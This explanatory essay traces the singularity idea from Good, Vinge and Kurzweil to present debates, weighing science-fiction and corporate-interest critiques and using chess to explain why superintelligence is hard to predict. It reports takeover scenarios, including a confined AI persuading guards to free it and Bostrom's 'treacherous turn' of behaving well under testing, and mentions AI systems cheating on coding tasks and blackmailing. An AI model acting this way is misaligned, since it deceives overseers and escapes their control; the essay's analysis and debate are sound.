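# The technological singularity: why it is disputed, and why superintelligence is hard to picture

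## What is the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and people can no longer foresee or control change. Writers on technology borrowed the word from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. In physics, the usual example is the centre of a black hole, which lies behind an event horizon, a boundary that lets no signal out. Some people use the technological term to mean runaway growth, while others mean a boundary beyond which people cannot predict the future.

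I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil did most to shape the idea of the singularity. They did so before today's language models existed, reasoning from computer hardware and biology. The argument is now mostly about language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can thereby answer questions or write prose and computer code. An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems.

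### From Good to Kurzweil

Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, had an early form of the idea in 1951. He expected that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). Muehlhauser dates the first version of Good's argument to 1959.

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the full version six years later. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention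 people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers use the term recursive self-improvement for this loop, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) welcomed the prospect and opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought the first one would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he declined to guess what principles its successors would devise. He considered it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth), but none did.

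The term "technological singularity" in its present sense comes from Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He credited an earlier use of "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann's colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress and a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and without it people would only get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

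Vinge's main analogy was with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by imagining the possibilities. He argued that minds able to run such simulations at far higher speed would be as different from humans as humans are from other animals. He named four routes to such minds: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, and he based his predicted date mainly on its steady improvement. Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

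He also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design, and the runaway would never start. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) presented the singularity as one scenario among several, though it was the one he had been "peddling for a long time".

Kurzweil, an American inventor, based his forecast on the claim that progress speeds up exponentially in evolutionary processes, among which he counted technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each stage of such a process produces more capable methods, which create the next stage. He also argued that a technology draws in more money and effort as it becomes more cost-effective, which adds a second layer of growth. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth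 century and found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

No single technique can sustain exponential growth. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, held that each technique follows an S-curve: progress is slow, then rapid, then levels off. A new technique then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and the successive S-curves together form the long exponential trend.

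He estimated that the pace of progress doubles about every decade. At that rate, he calculated, 25 calendar years would bring a century of progress at the 2001 pace, and the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of it. The first figure works if each decade is counted at the pace it ends with: ten years at double pace, ten at four times and five at eight times make 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. If the pace doubles smoothly, the totals are lower, about 67 and 14,800 years, but the conclusion is much the same.

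Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* put the singularity at 2045, and a machine able to pass for human in conversation, the Turing test, at 2029. The research group behind AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructed how he reached the later date:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
- The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's purchases will add at least 10²⁶ computations per second. That is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together.
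- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and a single year's production will exceed his estimate for humanity a billion times over.

AI Impacts could not see why the great disruption should come at the factor of a billion rather than at parity, in the early 2030s. The predicted date depends as much on that choice of threshold as on the growth of hardware. Kurzweil did not think hardware would be enough, and he expected the software to come from an exponentially growing understanding of the brain.

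### Three ideas under one name

Vinge, Kurzweil and Good were describing slightly different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted the discussion into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

The first is accelerating change, which he associated with Kurzweil. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In its strong form, change follows curves smooth enough for people to predict when particular inventions will arrive. An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor in every equal interval and has a finite value at every date. A hyperbolic curve such as 1/(T − t) doubles in ever shorter intervals and has no finite value at the date T, which makes T a singularity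 in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil granted that his own curves contain no real break, but said that very fast growth looks like one to people with unaided brains.

Vinge's event horizon school holds that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from the past, in a way that new gadgets could not. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where it will move, a person must play chess at its level.

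Yudkowsky placed himself and Good in the third school, the intelligence explosion. Technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong version of the claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is below one, the total gain is limited. For example, if every gain leads to half a further gain, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never passes 2. If every gain leads to 1.1 further gains, the terms grow and only physical limits cap the total.

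A person can accept any one of these ideas and reject the other two. Von Neumann, as Vinge read him, saw acceleration without any superhuman mind. Alternatively, technology could advance steadily for three centuries until engineers built a single machine far more intelligent than they were, which never improved itself. There would be no acceleration or intelligence explosion, yet the builders might be unable to predict what the machine would do next. An explosion could also begin after a long period of steady progress, and observers might still forecast its broad results. Yudkowsky thought that the three core claims support one another, but that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes both that prediction still works after that point and that the new minds will not break the trend.

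Writers have used the word "singularity" inconsistently, and AI alignment researchers now seldom use it, according to AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI safety. These researchers more often speak of take-off, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which may be fast or slow. Company leaders still like the older term. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", while describing the transition as "one crazy exponential" without a decisive tipping point. His usage is closest to the accelerating-change meaning, and someone could agree with him and still expect no intelligence explosion.

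### What "superintelligence" means

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually every field of thought. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case that superintelligence would arrive within the first third of this century. He distinguished three forms of it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them.

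A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute, and the outside world would seem almost motionless to it. Vinge had called this "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that speed alone would achieve much. In his example, a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never reach a human insight.

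A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. It does best on work that can be split into parallel parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. The reading-group guide gives an example of how this differs from greater speed. A person who works ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once will find it only a little sooner than one.

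Following Bostrom, Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. It can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. Bostrom compared its advantage over humans to the gap between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental capacity. This form of superintelligence is the hardest to quantify because nobody has a clear way to multiply the quality of thought by ten.

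The forms of superintelligence differ in what Bostrom called direct reach, the tasks each is good at from the start. He thought they had the same indirect reach, because any one of them could eventually build the others.

### Five claims

In the full scenario, a machine far more intelligent than humans arrives soon, and humans lose control of the future. This scenario combines five claims, each with its own defenders and critics.

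1. AI can far exceed human ability. Good held this, while the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, whom Vinge cites as the respected opponents of his day, argued against the possibility of machine minds.

2. It will do so soon. Kurzweil's 2045 is the best-known date. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, disputed his assumption that the understanding needed for the software grows exponentially and will be ready when the hardware is.

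3. It will do so suddenly. In a long-running debate Yudkowsky argued for an abrupt jump, as one AI project improves itself, and the economist Robin Hanson for a more gradual process spread across many. AISafety.info points out that both eventually expect very fast change. In the sudden version that Bostrom sketched for Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), the passage to superintelligence takes weeks or even hours.

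4. The gap in intelligence will give the machine prediction and control of people. Vinge thought that nobody could keep such a machine confined, since a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its guards would sooner or later offer them "helpful advice" that set it free. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who believed that rules or physical barriers would let people examine the machine's results and use them safely.

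5. People can say something useful about it beforehand. Kurzweil believed so, although he admitted that in the 1980s he had found it hard to see past the arrival of superhuman machines. The event-horizon school denies it in its strong form.

The next three claims depend on the first, but someone can accept the first and reject the rest. Superintelligence could be possible but still centuries away. It could also arrive soon but gradually. The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but predicts a slow take-off, in which growth is continuous and only later becomes extremely fast. The fourth claim, that a superintelligence will predict and control people, is itself a forecast of how it will behave, so anyone who takes the fifth claim to mean that its behavior is wholly unknowable cannot consistently assert the fourth.

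## Does the scenario's debt to science fiction count against it?

Many critics distrust all five claims because the scenario resembles a familiar plot. Vinge himself wrote novels about the singularity. The science writer Philip Ball, in an October 2026 essay for Prospect, traced the story of artificial beings that threaten humanity back to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). In Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920), factory-made workers called robots rebel and wipe out the human race. Ball wrote that it is a short leap from there to Skynet, the hostile computer network of the *Terminator* films. He thinks the AI industry has used this history to set the terms of the debate, so that journalists respond to its warnings with awe when they should question them.

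James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, made a similar case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema. He argued that a narrative thought experiment now serves as a "quasi-political forecast", and that people repeated the early speculations until they "acquired the weight of prophecy". In his view, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* completed the change by sorting wild speculation into categories, which made it look scientific.

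This critique contains three separate objections. The first is that the idea came from fiction, so it should carry no weight as a forecast. The second is that people have met the story so often that it feels more likely than it is. The third is that AI companies and the movement around AI risk gain money and influence by telling it.

### Where the idea came from

The scenario does owe a debt to fiction. When Turing said in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control, he referred his audience to the novel *Erewhon*. Researchers also influenced fiction, since Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on fiction. A reader can check its central step, from greater intelligence to better machine design, without knowing who first thought of it.

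O'Sullivan's own history is mostly about mathematicians and Cold War strategists. He also says von Neumann foresaw machines that improve their own design, but Ulam, in his recollection, mentions only accelerating progress.

The objection works better as what philosophers call a debunking argument, in which someone explains a belief by a cause that would have produced it whether or not it was true. Suppose people who grew up on these films would find a machine takeover plausible 80% of the time if it were a real danger, and also 80% of the time if it were not. Because the two figures are equal, their feeling that a takeover is plausible is not evidence for or against it, and they should base their odds on the rest of the evidence.

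Tracing the belief to science fiction removes one reason for holding it but doesn't show that it is false. Someone with an independent argument for the belief is unaffected. The same criticism applies to the opposite intuition, since a person may find the scenario silly only because it resembles a film.

An American public-radio essayist went further in a 2015 piece carried by GBH, writing that the singularity "is science fiction" because nobody had yet built anything as intelligent as an amoeba. This reason depends on a meaning of "intelligent" that excludes systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of protein molecules.

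Most of the essay is about ethics. It disputes Bostrom's claim that people must give superintelligent machines human values. The essayist argues that if machines cannot have values, the talk of values is misplaced and engineers are only making safe appliances, but if machines can have values, they are persons, and imposing human values on them amounts to slavery.

The dilemma leaves out systems that pursue a goal without being persons, as a chess program does. Even if it were sound, it would show only that building such machines is wrong, not that nobody will build them.

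### Cegłowski's six premises

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, tried to judge both the argument and its trappings. In a talk that he posted on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), he called the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope". He then listed six premises that he thought Bostrom's argument needs:

1. Thinking minds exist, so minds are possible.
2. The brain is an ordinary arrangement of matter, which people could in principle copy in electronics.
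3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Evolution produced the cheetah, but it reached the faster motorcycle only by way of human engineers. Some minds may likewise lie beyond evolution's direct reach.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. A machine mind would run at the speed of electronics and could redesign itself without relearning everything at a human pace.
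6. Whatever its goals, the machine would want to improve itself.

None of these premises comes from a novel. Cegłowski granted that most people will find the second easy to accept, and he thought nobody knew how far a mind could surpass the human level. He objected mainly to the last two premises and to the word "intelligence", which he considered too loosely defined for anyone to know whether it can be maximised.

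Cegłowski disputed the speed premise by pointing out that children need years of contact with the world and with other people, and that more intelligent animals take longer to develop. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded, replied that a machine can pool experience. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years sees about 100,000, roughly as many as Britain's health service sees in 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of the service's data would have the equivalent of some 50,000 years of practice. This equates reading a record with treating a patient, so it only partly answers Cegłowski's point about interaction.

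He gave three arguments against the self-improvement premise. The cleverest person he ever knew was a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*, so intelligence need not bring ambition. The brain is too interconnected for a surgeon to find the part that is good at neurosurgery and keep operating on it to become a better surgeon, and a machine mind may be too. Existing AI improved when engineers trained fairly simple networks on large amounts of data, which left no obvious part for the machine to keep tweaking.

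MIRI answered that a program, unlike a brain, can install a faster method of calculation or copy its own code. It agreed that engineers might design systems with limited aims, but doubted that they would do so by default, since a system that solves more problems earns more money.

Cegłowski also doubted that a superintelligence could control people. He said that Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus in the 1930s. MIRI replied that people are easier to persuade or hire than cats, and that a program with an internet connection could do both.

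All these objections would be just as strong if nobody had ever written a robot story. Cegłowski's cultural critique instead relied on what he called the outside view. He imagined visitors in robes and beads who give an irrefutable argument that a UFO is coming. A sensible person would still decline to join them, because everything about them suggests a cult. Belief in superintelligence looked similar to him because it involves an all-powerful being, several routes to immortality, great urgency and a need for donations. A science-fiction writer who had written about such machines endorsed Cegłowski's talk in Boing Boing (2016), calling the idea of superintelligence "fundamentally evidence-free".

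Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists earlier predictions that technology would end civilisation through nuclear war, pollution or overpopulation, none of which has come true. This record gives the outside view some weight and is a good reason to start with a low probability. But it cannot settle a particular case, as MIRI argued. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many people before them had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost.

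Cegłowski's own opening example supports the same conclusion. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. He added that they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of minds, so both sides should be less confident.

Some of the scenario's claims rest on more than intuition. Cegłowski's first four premises support the claim that AI can far exceed human ability. In *Superintelligence*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning behind today's language models, also thought that machines smarter than people are possible, but he was far from certain that they could be wildly smarter, because many computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow. He thought precise dates belonged in a science-fiction film, and gave the example of a forecast of 20,000 years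 of progress within a century, which is Kurzweil's figure. The claim that superintelligence will come soon still rests on trends, which people can measure and dispute. The claim that it will come suddenly depends on how much each improvement adds to the next, which can also be measured, but no measurement supports Bostrom's transition of weeks or hours.

The claim that superior intelligence will let a machine predict and control people is the most vulnerable to this objection. Its defenders usually begin with an image, such as a person among ants or a prisoner who outthinks the guards. MIRI argues that a machine could influence people by hiring and persuading them, but this falls well short of showing that it could foresee and steer the behavior of a whole population. The common image of a machine that resents its makers has even less support outside fiction.

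### Vivid stories and probability

A writer in Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) suggested that a person's position on AI may depend on how deeply they internalised *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, provides the best-known evidence that stories can distort judgments of probability. They studied the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. This is impossible because every case of "A and B" is also a case of A.

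In the most famous experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The longer description fits the portrait better, and 85% of the students chose it, although it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

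In another experiment, at a 1982 conference in Istanbul, 115 professional forecasters estimated the probability of events in the following year. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion supplied a cause and made the suspension easier to imagine, so forecasters gave the less probable scenario more than three times the probability. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contradiction.

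People make the mistake less often when they count cases. When a question about a health survey asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who had had a heart attack and were over 55 than for men who had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman instead asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, the share who made the mistake fell to 25%.

These experiments only partly support the familiarity objection. The participants read a sentence or two, so applying the result to a lifetime of films is an extrapolation. Added detail multiplied the forecasters' estimates without making anyone confident, since the estimates stayed below half a percent. The error is also specific to detailed stories. A film's story of a defence network that becomes self-aware and launches missiles should seem less probable than the general claim that AI will somehow cause a catastrophe.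 The same bias can make people underrate the general claim, because it gives them nothing to picture.

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky himself complained about people who bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in discussions of AI risk as though the films were historical cases. Writers choose events because they make a good story, so the events in a film are not a sample of what actually happens. Even people who reject a film's scenario may start from it when they make their own predictions, and adjust too little. Yudkowsky's warning does not prove that his own intuitions are uninfluenced by fiction, but it means his argument has to hold up without relying on it.

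Fiction may also make people complacent. Its machines usually think like people, with grudges and a desire to rule, so an audience may feel safe with a machine that shows neither. MIRI pointed out that films give both sides a chance of winning because that makes better drama, and drew a comparison with rats, which people once fought with clubs and cats and now fight with traps, poison and birth control. *RUR* is an exception, since the humans lose. Nobody has measured whether such stories raise or lower people's estimates overall, so a critic cannot assume that correcting for fiction would lower them.

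### Who gains from the story

O'Sullivan's main objection is that company leaders who warn of a dangerous superintelligence while racing to build it present themselves as its indispensable guardians, which attracts investment and deflects democratic oversight. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, the former US congressman Adam Kinzinger applied this argument to events in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and new rules, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within a day. Kinzinger found the sequence convenient, though he did not claim that anyone had staged it.

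The charge became sharper after Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. At the end of November, Amodei proposed five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A conservative commentator replied in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that the proposed rules would rely on institutions tied to Anthropic, its investors and its founders' associates.

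In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejected the idea that AI companies invented the danger. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders held these views before they had companies, and that such a plot would be foolish.

For the first, he cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

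Such figures vary with the question and with who answers it. In the previous survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The share giving at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one wording drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The audience at the Harvard event in that study gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand.

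The surveys are good evidence that the worry extends well beyond people with company shares, but weaker evidence that it is correct. AI researchers may be influenced by the same films as everyone else, and skill in building AI does not make someone good at forecasting human extinction. Ball makes a related point in Prospect, saying that AI researchers have long held a view of the human mind that conflicts with the view of people who study it.

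Alexander's second reason is that Amodei took part in a recorded debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This makes it very unlikely that he invented the concern to sell a product. Even Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile account of the movement, concedes that most of its members are sincere. But a sincere belief can still be profitable, and investors or journalists may give most attention to the believers whose message suits them.

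The companies' behaviour also fits poorly with a publicity campaign. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, notes that they discourage current staff from talking about extinction, and that worried employees keep resigning to speak. He also cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Kinzinger himself blames the industry's frightening talk for much of the public opposition to its data centres.

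O'Sullivan also complains that attention to superintelligence draws attention away from present harms, such as the automated management of warehouse workers, whatever anyone's motives are. MIRI had guessed that concern about one danger of AI would instead increase concern about others. Neither offered a measurement. If O'Sullivan is right, governments have a reason to divide their effort differently, but the probability of a superintelligence stays the same. Likewise, a law could favour Anthropic over its competitors and still address a real danger, so lawmakers have to examine the danger and the law's beneficiaries separately.

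## Why is it hard to say what a superintelligence would do?

As a young fiction writer, Vinge ran into the barrier to prediction that he later called the singularity. In 1962, while in high school, he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about connecting a living mind to a computer. It was published four years later, according to Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024). He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he once tried something similar and sent it to the magazine editor John W. Campbell. Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account of this from a collection of his stories.

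Superintelligence is hard to portray even in fiction. A novelist can put a faster-than-light ship in a story without knowing how to build one, but has to think of the clever plans that a cleverer character would make. The novelist can spend a month on a decision that the character makes in a second, or arrange the plot so that a poor plan works. These techniques can imitate a mind that thinks faster than a human, but not one that has ideas no human would have.

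### Why a weaker player cannot foresee the moves

Campbell's remark applies more generally, and Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's example of Deep Blue. A weak player who could foresee all of Deep Blue's moves could play them himself and do as well as it does. He plays much worse, so he can't foresee them all. For the same reason, Deep Blue's programmers had to give up knowing what it would play in order to build a program that played better than they did.

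This argument applies only to prediction without a machine's help, since anyone can forecast a program's moves by running a second copy. A reader of the Arbital article objected that a person could also work through the program's calculations on paper. In principle they could, but it would take impossibly long, and the person would only be acting as a slow computer. The argument also fails in games simple enough for people to play perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, where no opponent can find a better move than the ones a competent adult already knows.

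People can also predict some of a stronger player's moves. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that versions of two strong chess programs, Leela and Stockfish, match human players' moves about 43% and 38% of the time. So someone who guessed that Stockfish would play the human move would be right in more than a third of those positions. But a player can lose a game because of a few moves they didn't predict.

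### Why the result is easier to predict

Someone who cannot foresee the moves may still foresee who will win. Vingean uncertainty is this combination: being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions while being able to predict that it will reach its goal. LessWrong explains it with an imaginary second program, RandomBlue:

1. On each turn, a spectator gives a probability to every move that Deep Blue could make. If there are 20 legal moves and the spectator has no idea which is best, each gets 5%.
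2. RandomBlue chooses its move at random, using exactly the spectator's probabilities.
3. On any single turn, the spectator therefore has the same expectations of both programs.
4. Over a whole game, the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

The spectator gives the same odds for each move by Deep Blue and RandomBlue but expects different results from their games, because the spectator cannot calculate far enough ahead to know which move is best. Deep Blue plays the move it rates most likely to win, so the 5% figures only reflect the spectator's ignorance of which move that is. RandomBlue's choice has no connection with winning. A move that looks bad is therefore probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the spectator has probably missed something.

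In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it could mean for him to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster. He plays too badly to tell the two apart, and would guess the same next move for both. He concludes that his belief predicts the game will end with Kasparov winning, and that a draw or a loss would count against it.

He compared this with being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but can predict the arrival, knowing only that the friend wants him to catch his flight and can find the way. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins fit the same description without being intelligent, since nobody can predict one toss, yet a thousand tosses will give close to 500 heads. But if the police close a road, the driver takes another one and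 still reaches the airport, whereas nothing brings the total back to half if someone bends the coin.

Chess players can put a number on how predictable a result is. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. That could mean 82 wins and 18 draws in a hundred games. For a lead of 760 points, 10^(−1.9) is about 0.0126, so E is 1/1.0126, or about 0.99. The formula uses no information about the moves.

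*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, by the blogger titotal, gives a rating of 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and an estimated 3549 for the chess engine Stockfish 14. Under the Elo formula, this 696-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of about 0.98 against Carlsen. For titotal, who is rated about 1100, the formula puts the odds of beating Stockfish at about one in 1.3 million, though it is only a crude guide at such large gaps.

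### From the chessboard to the world

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares extend this reasoning beyond chess in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will get the outcome it is steering toward. But the chess prediction relies on fixed rules, a known goal and a long record of games, none of which we have for a superintelligence acting in the world.

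The stronger chess player can be expected to win partly because both sides start with equal pieces. The amateur player titotal tested this by playing the chess engine Stockfish with some of the engine's pieces removed. titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish had no queen, and about half when it had no bishops. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and needed some 30 more to get a win.

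Other programs cope better with missing pieces. Leela's developers have trained versions of it to play this way. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that one of them won 18 games against humans and lost five. It performed at the level of an international master against the nine titled players it met. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the international master Kacper Drozdowski convincingly beat a version that started without its knights. He had not managed this when Leela played without its queen and he played without a knight. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that results from casual online games probably overstate the program's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap.

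Greater skill can therefore make up for fewer resources, but only up to a point that depends on the game and on both players. Nobody knows what disadvantage in a conflict between an AI and humanity would be equivalent to playing chess without a queen. Secrets, new inventions and the chance to turn opponents against each other would favour the more intelligent side, as titotal acknowledges, but humans would start with control of the armies and power stations.

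It is also hard to know what a superintelligence would want. Yudkowsky could predict Kasparov's win because he knew Kasparov wanted to win. But he and Soares argue that the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict". If so, we could be sure that it would reach its goal and still not know what outcome to expect. They need a further argument that many different goals would lead a machine to do similar things.

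The main difficulty is that nobody has ever watched a superintelligence pursue a goal in the world, whereas a chess rating sums up many games. Even a dominant chess engine can misjudge a position. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human sees at once that it's a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without progress.

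The claim that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humans needs evidence about the conflict as well as the machine's intelligence. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including whether a hostile AI would succeed.

### Does the difficulty count for or against the idea?

Some critics think a claim has no real content if nobody can make it concrete. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* complained that belief in the singularity relies on "hand-waving", the science-fiction term for an unexplained leap in technology. Its example was Vinge's own novella *True Names*, in which a leftover scrap of government software slowly grows into the first self-aware machine. Vinge explains this in a few paragraphs near the end.

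In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a more careful version of the objection. They run a company that builds AI to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer. They want the theory behind Yudkowsky and Soares's warning to make predictions about weaker systems, which people could check without waiting for a superintelligence. A theory that only makes predictions about a future superintelligence is unfalsifiable in practice, and they consider this method closer to theology than to science.

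Yudkowsky and Soares say that their theory of "alien drives" predicts the misbehavior seen in existing AI systems, including cheating on coding tasks and blackmail. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans cheat and blackmail too, so this misbehavior better supports the theory that AI systems have human-like drives. Both sides are explaining behavior that had already occurred, and these examples don't show which theory is right. A useful test would require the two sides to make different predictions before seeing the results.

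Defenders of the idea argue that this lack of detail is to be expected, because people would be unable to describe the plans of a machine far more intelligent than they are. The engineer Kevin Warwick said that people could not bargain with a machine that thinks "in dimensions you can't conceive of".

*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015), the source of Warwick's remark, compared this reasoning to a dispute about God. One argument against a good and all-powerful God is that some suffering seems to serve no purpose, as when a deer dies in a forest fire that nobody sees. Sceptical theists answer that human minds are too limited to know what reasons God might have. Danaher found a similar argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Critics had proposed testing an AI in a sealed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom replied that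 an unfriendly AI might behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop, which he called the treacherous turn. Both Bostrom and the sceptical theists appeal to a mind beyond human understanding to reject an inference from how things seem to how they are.

Danaher reasoned that if a clever enough machine can hide its intelligence, Google's self-driving car might already be hiding its own. Someone could call this absurd and go back to trusting careful tests, or take it seriously and conclude that all AI research should stop, which goes further than Bostrom did. Danaher used this conflict to argue that the debate needs a better standard for which mere possibilities deserve attention.

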